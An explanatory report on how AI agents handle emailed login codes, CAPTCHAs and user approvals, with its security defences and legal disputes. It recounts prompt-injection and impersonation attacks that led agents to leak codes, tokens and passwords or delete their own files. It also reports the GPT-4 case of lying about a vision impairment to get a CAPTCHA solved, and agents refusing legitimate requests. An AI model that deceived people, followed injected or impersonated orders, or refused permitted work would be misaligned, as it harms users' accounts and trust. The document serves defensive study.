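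Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that this is the wrong boundary, because it interrupts useful transfers between sites and misses leaks within a site, such as private account details posted in a public comment. Emailed codes support their argument, since almost every code has to move from a mail site to another site. SOPGuard would ask the user about each transfer, even the legitimate ones, and users would soon learn to approve them.

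SPIDES instead labels individual parts of a page. On a shopping page, it might mark the price as trusted and public, a customer review as untrusted, and the last digits of a saved card as readable only by the user and the shop. It hides untrusted and private parts from the model behind placeholders. If the model requests an untrusted part, the software marks all the model's later actions as possibly influenced by an attacker and requires the user's approval for consequential ones.

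The researchers tested SPIDES with five models on 28 simulated websites. They let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever it had read untrusted text, so that the results wouldn't depend on how well each model resisted. SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks, while 53 to 73 per cent succeeded against SOPGuard. SPIDES completed 67 to 86 per cent of the ordinary tasks, averaging 1.84 approval requests per completed task.

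Those results depend on correct labels and a user who never approves a harmful request. SPIDES also needs websites to label their own pages, which they don't yet do. Microsoft has added experimental support for information-flow control to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. In that setting, software can infer useful labels from whether a project is public or private.

### A code that may go only to its sender

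The same method can protect an emailed code. Suppose Maria asks her agent to log in to a train company's website, and the company emails her a code. Software outside the model reads the message, verifies who sent it and stores the digits with a list of permitted readers:

readers( code ) = { Maria, train company's site }

The model receives only a placeholder for the code. When it issues a command to type the code into a page, the software checks the page's real address and enters the digits only if that site is on the list of allowed sites.

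| Where the agent tries to send the code | On the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The train company's login page | Yes | The software enters it |
| A lookalike of that page | No | The software refuses |
| A reply on a public forum | No | The software refuses |
| A private message to Maria | Yes | The software delivers it |

As with a saved password, a convincing lookalike page makes no difference. The rule would also have stopped Comet from posting the login code on Reddit, even after it had started following the hostile text's instructions. The agent could still request a code, so Maria might receive one she didn't expect, but the attacker wouldn't get it.

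If the model must see the digits, the software has to apply the same list to everything the model writes afterwards. Otherwise the agent could pass on the code in another form, such as spelled out in words.

Unlike this rule, SPIDES would let the agent send private data to a site that isn't on the list if no untrusted content has influenced the agent. Maria could then have a code for a shared account forwarded to her husband. This exception depends on the software correctly identifying her as the source of the request.

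### What the rule would still miss

A site that needs a code may also have pages that strangers can read. If the code is for a forum account, the agent could post it in a public comment on that forum without breaking the rule. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that SPIDES can miss such leaks because its reader lists name whole sites, not the different people who use them. A stricter rule could permit a code only in the site's login field, but the software would need a reliable way to identify that field.

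The site that sent the code may also accept it for a purpose Maria didn't intend. A train company might use the same kind of code to confirm a login, a new email address or a refund to a different card. If hostile text gets the agent to start one of those changes, the agent can follow the rule by entering the code on the site that sent it and still approve the attacker's change. To catch this, the software would have to compare the purpose stated in the email with what Maria asked for, and not every email states a purpose.

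Some attacks don't need a code. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether injected text could get an agent with a read-only task to approve access for another service, on a consent page like those used for delegated access. An attacker who gets that approval can access the account without learning a password or code. Hostile text can also steer the agent after a legitimate login, when the rule about codes no longer has any effect.

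The labels can be wrong. Companies often send email from a different domain than the one where customers log in, or through an outside mailing service. Software that requires the domains to match exactly would refuse many genuine codes, but a generous list of exceptions could let a code go to the wrong place. The proposed machine-readable line in emails, naming the site a code is for, could help if the software also verified the sender.

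Missing labels are risky in SPIDES because, on sites the user has listed as trusted, it treats unlabelled content as trusted and public. If Maria listed her mail provider as trusted and the provider hadn't labelled her messages, SPIDES would let her codes go to any site and would treat a stranger's email as safe to act on.

Finally, the rule works only if the code doesn't reach the model by another route. SPIDES and Prismata both filter a text description of the page, but many computer-use agents work from screenshots, and a code in a screenshot has no label. The software would have to remove the digits from the image before the model sees it, or keep the agent out of the inbox and deliver codes directly to the login page.

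## Whose instruction or approval is enough?

A rule that lets Maria forward a code to her husband is safe only if the request came from Maria. Her employer, another agent, a website or a stranger posing as any of them could make the same request. The agent therefore has to judge both whether a party may ask for a code and whether the message came from that party.

### Who may ask for a code

The account's owner has the most authority over its codes. Maria can have her agent request, enter or relay a code because she could do so herself, but her authority covers only her own accounts. If her sister's bank sends a code to a shared family mailbox, Maria's access to the mailbox doesn't entitle her agent to use the code.

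The company that makes or deploys the agent can forbid things that Maria would allow, as Meta does when it filters login codes out of Muse's email, but it can't consent on her behalf to a login to her personal accounts. A work account belongs to her employer, who can decide whether any agent may use it. But the employer may struggle to enforce that decision. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports that corporate security teams have no central view of what Muse can access.

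Another agent has only the authority a person gave it. If Maria's calendar agent asks her booking agent for a code, the booking agent should treat the request as a claim about what Maria wants. A signed token naming both Maria and the calendar agent would support that claim, but a sentence such as "Maria asked me to get this" would not, since anyone can write it.

A website has no authority over the agent, but it sets the steps for its own login. When the sign-in page asks for the code the site has just sent, the agent can enter it because Maria wanted to log in there. The page's request doesn't authorize the agent to enter a code from another company.

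A stranger has no authority, so one who wants a code will usually pose as someone with authority. The order of authority therefore helps little unless the agent can tell where a message came from.

### One booking, four requests for a code

Maria asks her agent to book a flight to Lisbon through her airline account and lets it read her mailbox. During the task, the airline emails a six-digit code.

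**The code is for a login that Maria requested.** The agent presses the button for an emailed code on the airline's sign-in page, and the email arrives a few seconds later. The agent's own records show that Maria asked for this booking, that the agent requested a code moments ago, and that the page's address belongs to the airline. The agent can also check who sent the email and whether the text mentions a login or something else, such as a new email address for the account. If all this fits, entering the code does what Maria asked.

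**A request for the code appears in a chat box.** A support window opens on the airline's site with a request to paste in the code to confirm the booking. The airline's software, an employee, an outside contractor or someone who has broken into the chat system could be reading the chat, and the agent can't tell which. It can check whether the sign-in page has its own field for the code, in which case the login doesn't need the chat. Emails with codes also often include a warning not to share them with anyone, including staff. The agent should keep the code out of the chat. If the booking can't continue unless the code is entered there, the agent should ask Maria.

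**A message from Maria's account asks the agent to forward the code.** The agent can verify that the message came through her account and whether she has used the destination before, but not that she wrote it. Replying to ask whether it is really Maria proves nothing, because whoever controls the account will answer. A fingerprint confirmation on her phone would be much better evidence. The request is also odd, since Maria can read her own email and rarely needs a code sent to a new address.

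**A code arrives that the agent didn't request.** The agent is still comparing fares when the email comes, and it has no record of trying to log in. Maria may be signing in on her laptop, or someone who has learned her password may be trying to get into the account. The agent can't tell which from the email, but it doesn't need the code in either case. It should leave the code alone, tell Maria and avoid any link in the message, which could itself be part of an attack.

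A simple record of the codes the agent has requested would help in several of these situations. Software outside the model could keep the record so that hostile text couldn't alter it. But the record wouldn't help if hostile text had already led the agent to request the code, as it did with Comet.

### When someone else controls the user's account

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests at Okta, a company that sells login systems. Security researchers tested what happens when a stranger gives an agent orders from the user's own account. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on a person's own computer and take instructions through a chat app.

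In one test, the user had given an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 full access to a Mac, including Keychain, Apple's store for passwords and other secrets. The user normally controlled the agent through Telegram, and the researchers assumed an attacker had taken over that account. The attacker obtained an OAuth token.

In another test, an agent running the older Sonnet 4.5 sent a Wi-Fi password to an attacker through a Telegram bot. The agent could retrieve the password because the user had chosen "always allow" for some Keychain items.

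The failed assumption was that only the user writes from the user's account. A Telegram login normally protects a person's chats, but here it also protected everything the agent could reach on the Mac.

The models' judgement was inconsistent. Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to provide code that would have exposed them. Yet when a tester asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, the agent supplied it and then immediately warned the user to revoke it.

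Kirk and Daly also saw over-refusal, declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. After one agent decided that a conversation had gone too far, it refused to explain how the software stored a session token, although that information was public. It later reversed its decision. A user whose agent refused to continue in the middle of a booking would have reason to switch to a less careful one.

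One leak happened without an attacker. The researchers had an agent, running on a small model built without the usual safety restrictions, fill out an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent put its whole store of credentials, including passwords and keys, into the email field.

Okta gives no success rates, so these tests show what can happen but not how often. Okta also sells products for controlling what agents can access. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may refuse more of an attacker's requests but still can't tell who is using the phone.

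An attacker may not need the user's chat password. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta fixed within a day. According to Columbus, malware already running on the Mac could capture the token that controls the agent. In Wardle's demonstration, the hijacked session obtained the location of a linked iPhone, using commands that appeared to Muse to come from the user.

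Much simpler impersonation has also fooled agents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to mislead agents. In one, an outsider changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of the agent's owner. The agent accepted the name and tone as proof of identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

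In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify the owner by messaging the Discord account that might have been compromised. A third agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the outsider who had requested the reset confirmed it. All three agents knew they needed to check, but they asked the person whose identity or authority was in doubt.

### Meta's support assistant and the new email address

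A company's support agent takes requests from the public, so it usually knows less about the person writing than a personal agent does. In March 2026, Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including password resets, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Strangers then used the assistant to get into people's Instagram accounts.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which someone asks the assistant to link an Instagram account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code that let the requester reset the password. Intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant with pro-Iranian material. They also claimed to have hijacked short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

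Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a somewhat different account. It attributes the incident to a bug in a separate part of the system, which failed to check that the email address the requester supplied matched the one on the account, so the system sent a password reset link to the wrong address. Meta maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended".

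In both cases, the requester chose where to send the code that was meant to prove ownership. A code sent to an email address shows only that the person entering it can read mail there. It is evidence that they own the account only if the address already belonged to the account's owner. The assistant could therefore have handled every code correctly and still given someone else access to the account.

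The problem lasted longer than the first reports suggested. According to a filing in Maine reported by Gizmodo, the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek notes that the real number may be lower, because some people who reset a password and logged in may have been the rightful owners. The hijackings reportedly continued after Meta announced a fix, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

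Meta states that an intruder who had reset the password could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor login. Krebs on Security judges that even a texted code, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. Changing the email address evidently didn't change where the second factor came from, so controlling the new address didn't also give the intruder the second factor.

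After discovering the problem, Meta switched off the assistant and cancelled the reset links. It required anyone using the affected accounts to authenticate again, and promised to fix the email check before bringing the assistant back.

Willison (2026) comments that the case hardly counts as prompt injection, because Meta had let the assistant complete the whole account recovery process. A better-trained assistant might have become suspicious of some requests. But checking the email address needed no judgement, so the software that changes accounts could have done it for every request, however persuasive.

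### A payment code tied to the amount and payee

Identifying the right person isn't enough if they don't know what they are approving. European payment rules have addressed this problem since 2018. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while authenticating, and the code must become invalid if either changes.

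A bank could satisfy the linking requirement by adding the payment's details to the calculation behind an authenticator code:

code = Truncate( HMAC( K, amount + payee + fresh challenge ) )

As before, K is the shared secret key. The challenge is a new random number for each payment. If Maria approves €240 for the airline and an attacker changes the payee, the bank gets a different result from its calculation and rejects the code. An ordinary authenticator code would work for either payee.

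An agent that enters the code for Maria can undermine the rule even though the code works for only one payment. Suppose her bank texts her the amount, the payee and the code, and the agent copies only the digits. Maria hasn't seen the details that the bank sent for her protection. If hostile text led the agent to set up the wrong payment, the agent would enter a valid code for it.

The amount and payee also leave out details that matter to a traveller. The fare and the airline could both be correct while the flight is on the wrong day.

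### Tying an approval to the exact action

Kodathala and colleagues extend the payment rule to other actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In their view, an approval protects the user only if a hijacked agent can't produce it and it is tied to the exact action that follows.

In the threat model, the attacker completely controls the agent, including its model, its tools, the computer it runs on and any chat it can write in. The attacker can lie about an action, send repeated requests or change the details after the user has agreed. The user is honest but may not be paying attention. The only trusted components are the user's phone and a gateway, a separate computer that has to carry out every consequential action.

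The gateway works as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway a proposed action.
2. The gateway writes a standard record of it with every detail, including all the recipients and amounts.
3. The gateway calculates a digest, a short string that changes if any detail of the record changes.
4. The user's phone displays an approval card that the gateway has written from the record.
5. If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs the digest.
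6. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the action in its stored record, once.

In simplified form, the phone returns

signature = Sign( passkey, Hash( digest + approval number + random value ) )

If the agent later submits different details, the digest no longer matches and the gateway rejects the request. The approval number and the random value prevent anyone from reusing an old signature. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly recommend that an approval name the exact action and the approver, expire after a short time and work only once.

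### Why the display has to be trusted

A signature shows which digest the phone signed, but people can't read digests. The passkey doesn't display what it signs, so the user relies on the words on the screen. If the agent writes those words, it can describe one action and submit another.

In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user wants to email a report to their boss, but a hijacked agent adds a hidden copy to another address. The agent then describes the email accurately except for the copy. The researchers showed this description to 15 AI models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved the email. All 15 refused when they saw a card, written by the gateway, that listed both recipients.

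The gateway's card puts every recipient in its title and displays invisible characters. It can include the agent's explanation, but only in a collapsed box with a warning that the text may be false.

The researchers tested the design, which they call ASU, in 27,108 scripted trials. They also used 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection. These were the main results:

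| Test | Attacks that succeeded with a weaker approval | Attacks that succeeded with ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the action after approval | 100% | 0% |
| Agent lies, and a simulated user compares the display with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Agent lies, and a simulated user believes its explanation | 54% | 54% |
| Fifteen AI models act as approvers | 70% | 2% |

In the first test, the weaker approval covered a whole session instead of one action. In the other tests, the approver saw only the agent's description. An ordinary authenticator code did no better than the session-wide approval against an agent that changed the action after approval.

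The third row shows that a correct card didn't help a simulated user who relied on the agent's explanation next to it. Removing the explanation cut the attack success rate for that user to 5 per cent.

The AI approvers also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when they saw the gateway's card. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of those refusals, and without them the figure would have been about 2 per cent. These results are directly relevant to the products that already use a model to approve actions. They are weak evidence about people, because the study had no human participants and its simulated users made mistakes at rates the researchers had assumed.

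In the experiments, confirmation on a phone had no measurable advantage over a trustworthy confirmation on the agent's own computer. However, none of the experiments let the attacker control that computer's display, and the flaw in Muse's Mac app suggests that this possibility deserves attention. A phone also produces a signature that a bank or employer can check later.

Existing software often falls short of this standard. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks that developers use to build or run agents. An action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight frameworks where they could measure this. Developers can fix some of these problems themselves, but an "approve" button doesn't guarantee that the approved action is the one that runs.

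### How Muse asks for approval

Sentinel, Muse's checking component, can allow an action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives emails and purchases as examples of actions that need the user's approval.

The approval prompts go to the user without passing through the model, so hostile text that has misled Muse can't rewrite or answer them. This is clearly better than asking for a "yes" in the agent's own chat, where a hijacked agent controls the wording. This protection still depends on the user's device and on the user recognising that something is wrong.

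Meta's security design places additional limits on purchases, according to *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026). When a site already has the user's card, Muse shows the exact details of each checkout and asks for approval. On a new site, it can pay with a single-use card number that works only for one merchant, one amount and a limited time.

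The single-use number protects a purchase in roughly the way the European rule protects a payment code, because a stolen number won't work at another shop. Neither the number nor the linked code verifies what is in the basket, so the approval prompt has to show the user the flight's date and route.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts, like takeover, protect only users who pay attention. According to Techlicious, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic says this leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

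The 93 per cent figure doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of a coding agent's requests are probably reasonable. A better measure of carelessness would be how often users approve harmful requests.

Attackers can exploit fatigue by making a hijacked agent ask again and again. If a tired user wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 requests gets through is

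1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the software stops the agent after three refusals, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The one-in-ten error rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a limit on repeated requests matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven frameworks for such a limit, and none had one. In five of them, one model turn could create 20 pending requests.

In the simulations, limits reduced the success rate of flooding a user with requests from 100 per cent to between 45 and 60 per cent.

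Asking for approval less often may be safer, provided the software asks about the right actions. In another simulation, where each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next, attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the software asked about everything, 62 per cent when it never asked, and 31 per cent when it asked only about payments and new recipients. In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that the software no longer asked about. The ranking of the three approaches changed with the assumptions about user fatigue.

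Meta executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests reflexively. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has authorised them before.

It also tracks whether a program has read personal data. According to UncoverAlpha, each program Muse runs starts out "clean" and becomes "tainted" when it reads the user's data. Sentinel can let low-risk requests from a clean program through without asking, but requests from a tainted one go through the approval process. A program that looks up public flight times could work without interruptions, while one that had read Maria's mailbox would face more checks. This directs the user's attention to requests that could reveal something private.

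### Permission that continues

Permission for future actions means even fewer prompts, but the user has to agree before knowing what those actions will be. OpenAI's "always allow" setting for login codes in dots is one example. In Okta's test with the Wi-Fi password, the user had granted the Keychain permission before the attacker used it.

Kodathala and colleagues let users give continuing permission in ASU but keep most of the details fixed. A user who ticks "allow similar" when paying an airline could let the agent pay the same airline again, up to a set amount. The permission can't extend to a new recipient, account or web address. It applies to only one session, has an expiry date and can be used only a set number of times.

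Even this narrow permission can make a careless approval more harmful, because the approval can also cover later actions. The researchers simulated an agent that tried to use an earlier permission for a different recipient. With a simulated user who sometimes approved without reading, the attempts succeeded 70 per cent of the time when ASU offered continuing permission and 30 per cent when it didn't. With a more attentive simulated user, offering continuing permission reduced the success rate from 20 per cent to zero.

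According to Axios, users can also limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Meta promises a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and users can withdraw access at any time. Seeing planned actions is especially useful because a user can stop one before it happens.

A sensible standing permission for Maria's airline codes would cover only logins to her own account when the agent had requested a code within the past few minutes. It would end after the trip, and any other use of a code would still need her approval.

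## May an agent pass a check meant for a person?

Maria can let her agent use the codes her airline sends her because they protect her own account, and she bears most of the harm if the agent misuses one. A CAPTCHA on the airline's site also protects the airline and other people, by helping to keep out programs that copy fares or hold seats they never buy. People therefore disagree about whether Maria's permission is enough for her agent to solve it.

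### Whom a check protects

The same kind of check can serve different purposes. A texted code at login keeps strangers out of Maria's account. At sign-up, a texted code can limit how many accounts one person opens, because each account needs a phone number and phone numbers cost money. A CAPTCHA on a sign-up form keeps out spam, but one that appears after several wrong passwords protects the account's owner from a password-guessing program.

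If a bank has to refund stolen money, its second factor protects the bank as well as the customer. The customer's permission is therefore a weaker justification for an agent to pass that check than it would be for a newsletter login.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the abuses that CAPTCHAs are meant to prevent, including fake accounts, spam, misuse of promotions and the copying of protected content. These abuses mostly harm the site and its other users, so someone who tells an agent to get past a CAPTCHA is giving up a protection that belongs partly to others.

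### What each check establishes

| Check | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something completed a task meant to be hard for software | Who did it, and for whom |
| Emailed or texted code | The visitor can get messages sent to that address or number | Whether a person read the message |
| Touch on a security key | Someone touched the device | Whether it was the owner |
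| Passkey unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN | Someone unlocked the device in the owner's usual way | What they thought they were approving |

A correct login code has only ever shown access to a mailbox or phone, not that a person was present. Sites could still treat it as a sign of a person when, in most cases, a person had to copy it. But email programs could forward messages automatically long before AI agents existed, and AWS and Skyvern now rely on such forwarding to deliver login codes to software.

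Entering the correct one-time code doesn't show access to the right mailbox if the site fails to check where it sends the code, as in Meta's account recovery system. The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026), an account sponsored by the security company Reflectiz, describes the same failure on an insurer's website. In an authorised test, Reflectiz's agent received a login code in its own inbox and signed in.

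### The two signals in a passkey

A passkey comes closer to showing that a person is there. Ganesan explains that the data the device signs includes separate flags for user presence and user verification. The presence flag means that someone made a physical gesture, usually a touch. The verification flag means that the device also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. Altering either flag on the way to the site would invalidate the signature.

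Suppose Maria leaves her security key plugged into her laptop. If a colleague touches it, the key reports presence but not verification. If the colleague knows and enters her PIN as well, the key reports both. A site that has already checked a password may need only the touch, but a site that accepts a passkey alone has more reason to require the PIN too.

The flags are only as reliable as the device or program that sets them. A hardware key requires a physical touch, but a program that stores passkeys in software could set the flags without one. A site can ask for a signed statement of the device's make and model, but passkeys that sync between devices usually don't provide one.

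A computer-use agent can't touch Maria's security key. If she touches it for the agent, the site has evidence that a person was present at that moment, but not that anyone was present during the hour that followed.

Ganesan proposes credentials for agents that replace these flags with two others. One shows that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other shows that a person approved the action. An agent using these credentials wouldn't have to pass as human.

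### Early cases of agents and CAPTCHAs

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) describes the best-known early case. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

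The CAPTCHA correctly detected a human, but it also depends on the person solving the puzzle being the one who wants to get in, which wasn't the case here. The worker also relied on an honest answer and didn't get one.

In July 2025 Ars Technica reported on a Reddit user's screenshots of ChatGPT agent clicking a "Verify you are human" checkbox run by Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites. The agent said in its running commentary that the click was necessary to prove it wasn't a bot. No picture puzzle appeared. Such checkboxes depend mostly on signals from the browser, so the screenshots show that this session looked ordinary enough to pass, but not whether the agent could have solved a hard puzzle.

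### How well agents now solve the puzzles

*CaptchaMind* (2026) notes that even the strongest agents solved only about 40 per cent of the picture puzzles in a 2025 benchmark.

Scores have since risen sharply. In June 2026 Song and colleagues published a test of eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 per cent and GPT-5.4 70 per cent. Four of the eight models solved every distorted-text puzzle, but even Opus solved only 56 per cent of the puzzles that required selecting icons in order.

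Performance fell when the page was cluttered, and fell further when the test also checked how the agent had reached its answer, such as whether its clicks and drags made sense. Many commercial services check both the answer and the visitor's behaviour.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people solved 94 per cent of them, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 49 and 69 per cent. A much smaller model solved 11 per cent before the researchers trained it on similar puzzles and 72 per cent afterwards. The trained model did at least as well as the people on four of the 20 types.

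*CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found in October that agents still have trouble with exact counting, judging continuous shapes and carrying out steps in order.

These figures come from test environments the researchers built, so they don't measure success on real websites, where a commercial service may also consider a visitor's network address and browsing history. But the tested models are no longer the newest, so the scores probably understate how well today's best agents would do on the same puzzles.

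### What users have reported

Two reports from autumn 2026, both relayed by 凤凰网 (Ifeng), describe agents on real sites. Each is a user's account of a single attempt, so they show what may happen but not how often.

In early November a Reddit user wrote that the Sol model in OpenAI's Codex had offered to complete a human check on a web page, and did so after the user agreed. OpenAI had trained its earlier agent, Operator, to hand CAPTCHAs to the user, so if the report is accurate, the company's products have handled these checks differently. The model had permission from the user, but not from the site that set the check.

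In October another user had Grok Bot sign up for three AI services using the Bot's own mailbox. The Perplexity sign-up worked. The ChatGPT sign-up also worked, but the service disabled the account within half an hour. The email from Claude contained only a login button, and the Bot couldn't get the link behind it.

The user didn't know why. OpenAI may have detected an automated sign-up, but the account could have broken an unrelated rule. Either way, a site can let a visitor sign up and then judge the account by what it does. Judging accounts after sign-up matters more as agents get better at solving puzzles.

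### The case for letting an agent through

Disabled people have the strongest claim to have an agent pass these checks for them. Picture puzzles shut out many blind people, audio puzzles shut out many deaf people, and someone who is both may be unable to pass either. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has warned about this for years in a note titled *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*. Under its current accessibility guidelines, sites should not make login depend on a puzzle unless they offer another way to log in, but the level most organisations aim for allows puzzles that involve recognising objects in pictures.

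Much like a screen reader, an agent that solves the puzzle for a blind user makes the page usable for them. Takeover doesn't help this user, because it leaves them with the one step they can't do.

Supporters also appeal to user choice. Maria could solve the puzzle herself in ten seconds, and if her agent solves it instead, the airline still sells the same ticket to one customer with the same card. People already choose their own browsers, password managers and translation tools without asking each site, and supporters see an agent as another such tool.

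Those who would let agents pass these checks can add that refusals do little to stop abuse. A spammer can hire people to solve the puzzles or train a small model to do it. If only the well-known agents decline, the check mostly delays people who mean no harm.

### The case for leaving the check alone

A CAPTCHA doesn't have to stop every program to be useful. It only has to make abuse cost more than it earns. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, a spammer pays on average

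cost per account = c / s

Suppose each attempt at a CAPTCHA costs a spammer one cent and each fake account earns two cents. At a 40 per cent success rate, an account costs 2.5 cents and the spammer loses money, but at 70 per cent it costs about 1.4 cents and the spammer profits. The prices are invented, but the two success rates are close to those measured in 2025 and 2026. If widely available agents solve CAPTCHAs on request, spammers get a high success rate without building anything.

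The site also has no way to distinguish Maria's agent from a spammer's. Both send a correct answer from a browser, and nothing at that point shows that she means well or is buying only one ticket. Making an exception for Maria alone would do no harm, but if everyone had one, the check would be worthless and the airline's other customers would face fake bookings and sold-out fares.

The remaining objection is that the site's owner may not want automated visitors, even well-behaved ones. Maria can authorise her agent to act for her, but only the airline can permit automated access to its site.

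Having the user take over is a reasonable default when they can solve the puzzle, because it takes only a few seconds and keeps the check meaningful. If they can't solve it, the agent's refusal to help may cut them off from the service. The argument for letting the agent help is then much stronger, at least for one ordinary account or purchase on a site that doesn't prohibit agents. A site that does prohibit them is a harder case, because a user who solves its CAPTCHA hasn't obtained its consent to what the agent does afterwards.

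### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The leading legal dispute about that kind of consent involves Amazon and Perplexity's Comet browser. The issue is whether a customer's permission is enough when the site's owner has refused, though the dispute doesn't concern CAPTCHAs.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon had told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet's agent wasn't allowed there. It also alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that Perplexity had declined to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

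Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2016 that Facebook could shut out an outside company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

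On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet got into those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the order a week later, and *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that it never took effect.

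On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that much of the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages directly from Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click but never contact Amazon's servers.

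The law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges reasoned that an agent, however advanced, is a tool and not a person, and that receiving screenshots doesn't amount to entering Amazon's computers. The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon, with the agent's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

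The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as right on both the law and the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is now back before the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

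### What the ruling leaves open

The decision is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

Ropes & Gray warns that the law might treat an agent differently if its own servers contact a website. That could matter a great deal for dots, Muse and OpenAI's cloud browser, which all work from remote computers. Two companies could face different legal treatment for handling the same user's request because of where their agents' browsers run.

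The ruling also leaves sites free to set terms for their users. Ropes & Gray points to LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that copied data from LinkedIn's public pages. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the hacking law but later lost under LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

On the evening of 20 September, the day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse. It told shoppers in a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

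An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that sells restaurant meals under its own brand better than it fits a customer who sends a friend to collect dinner. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

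In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees a problem whichever side wins. If any site can set barriers by contract, people may break rules they never read while doing ordinary things online. But Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't back them. If only the user is responsible for the access, as the ruling suggests, the people Amazon can still pursue include its own customers.

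### Proof of personhood

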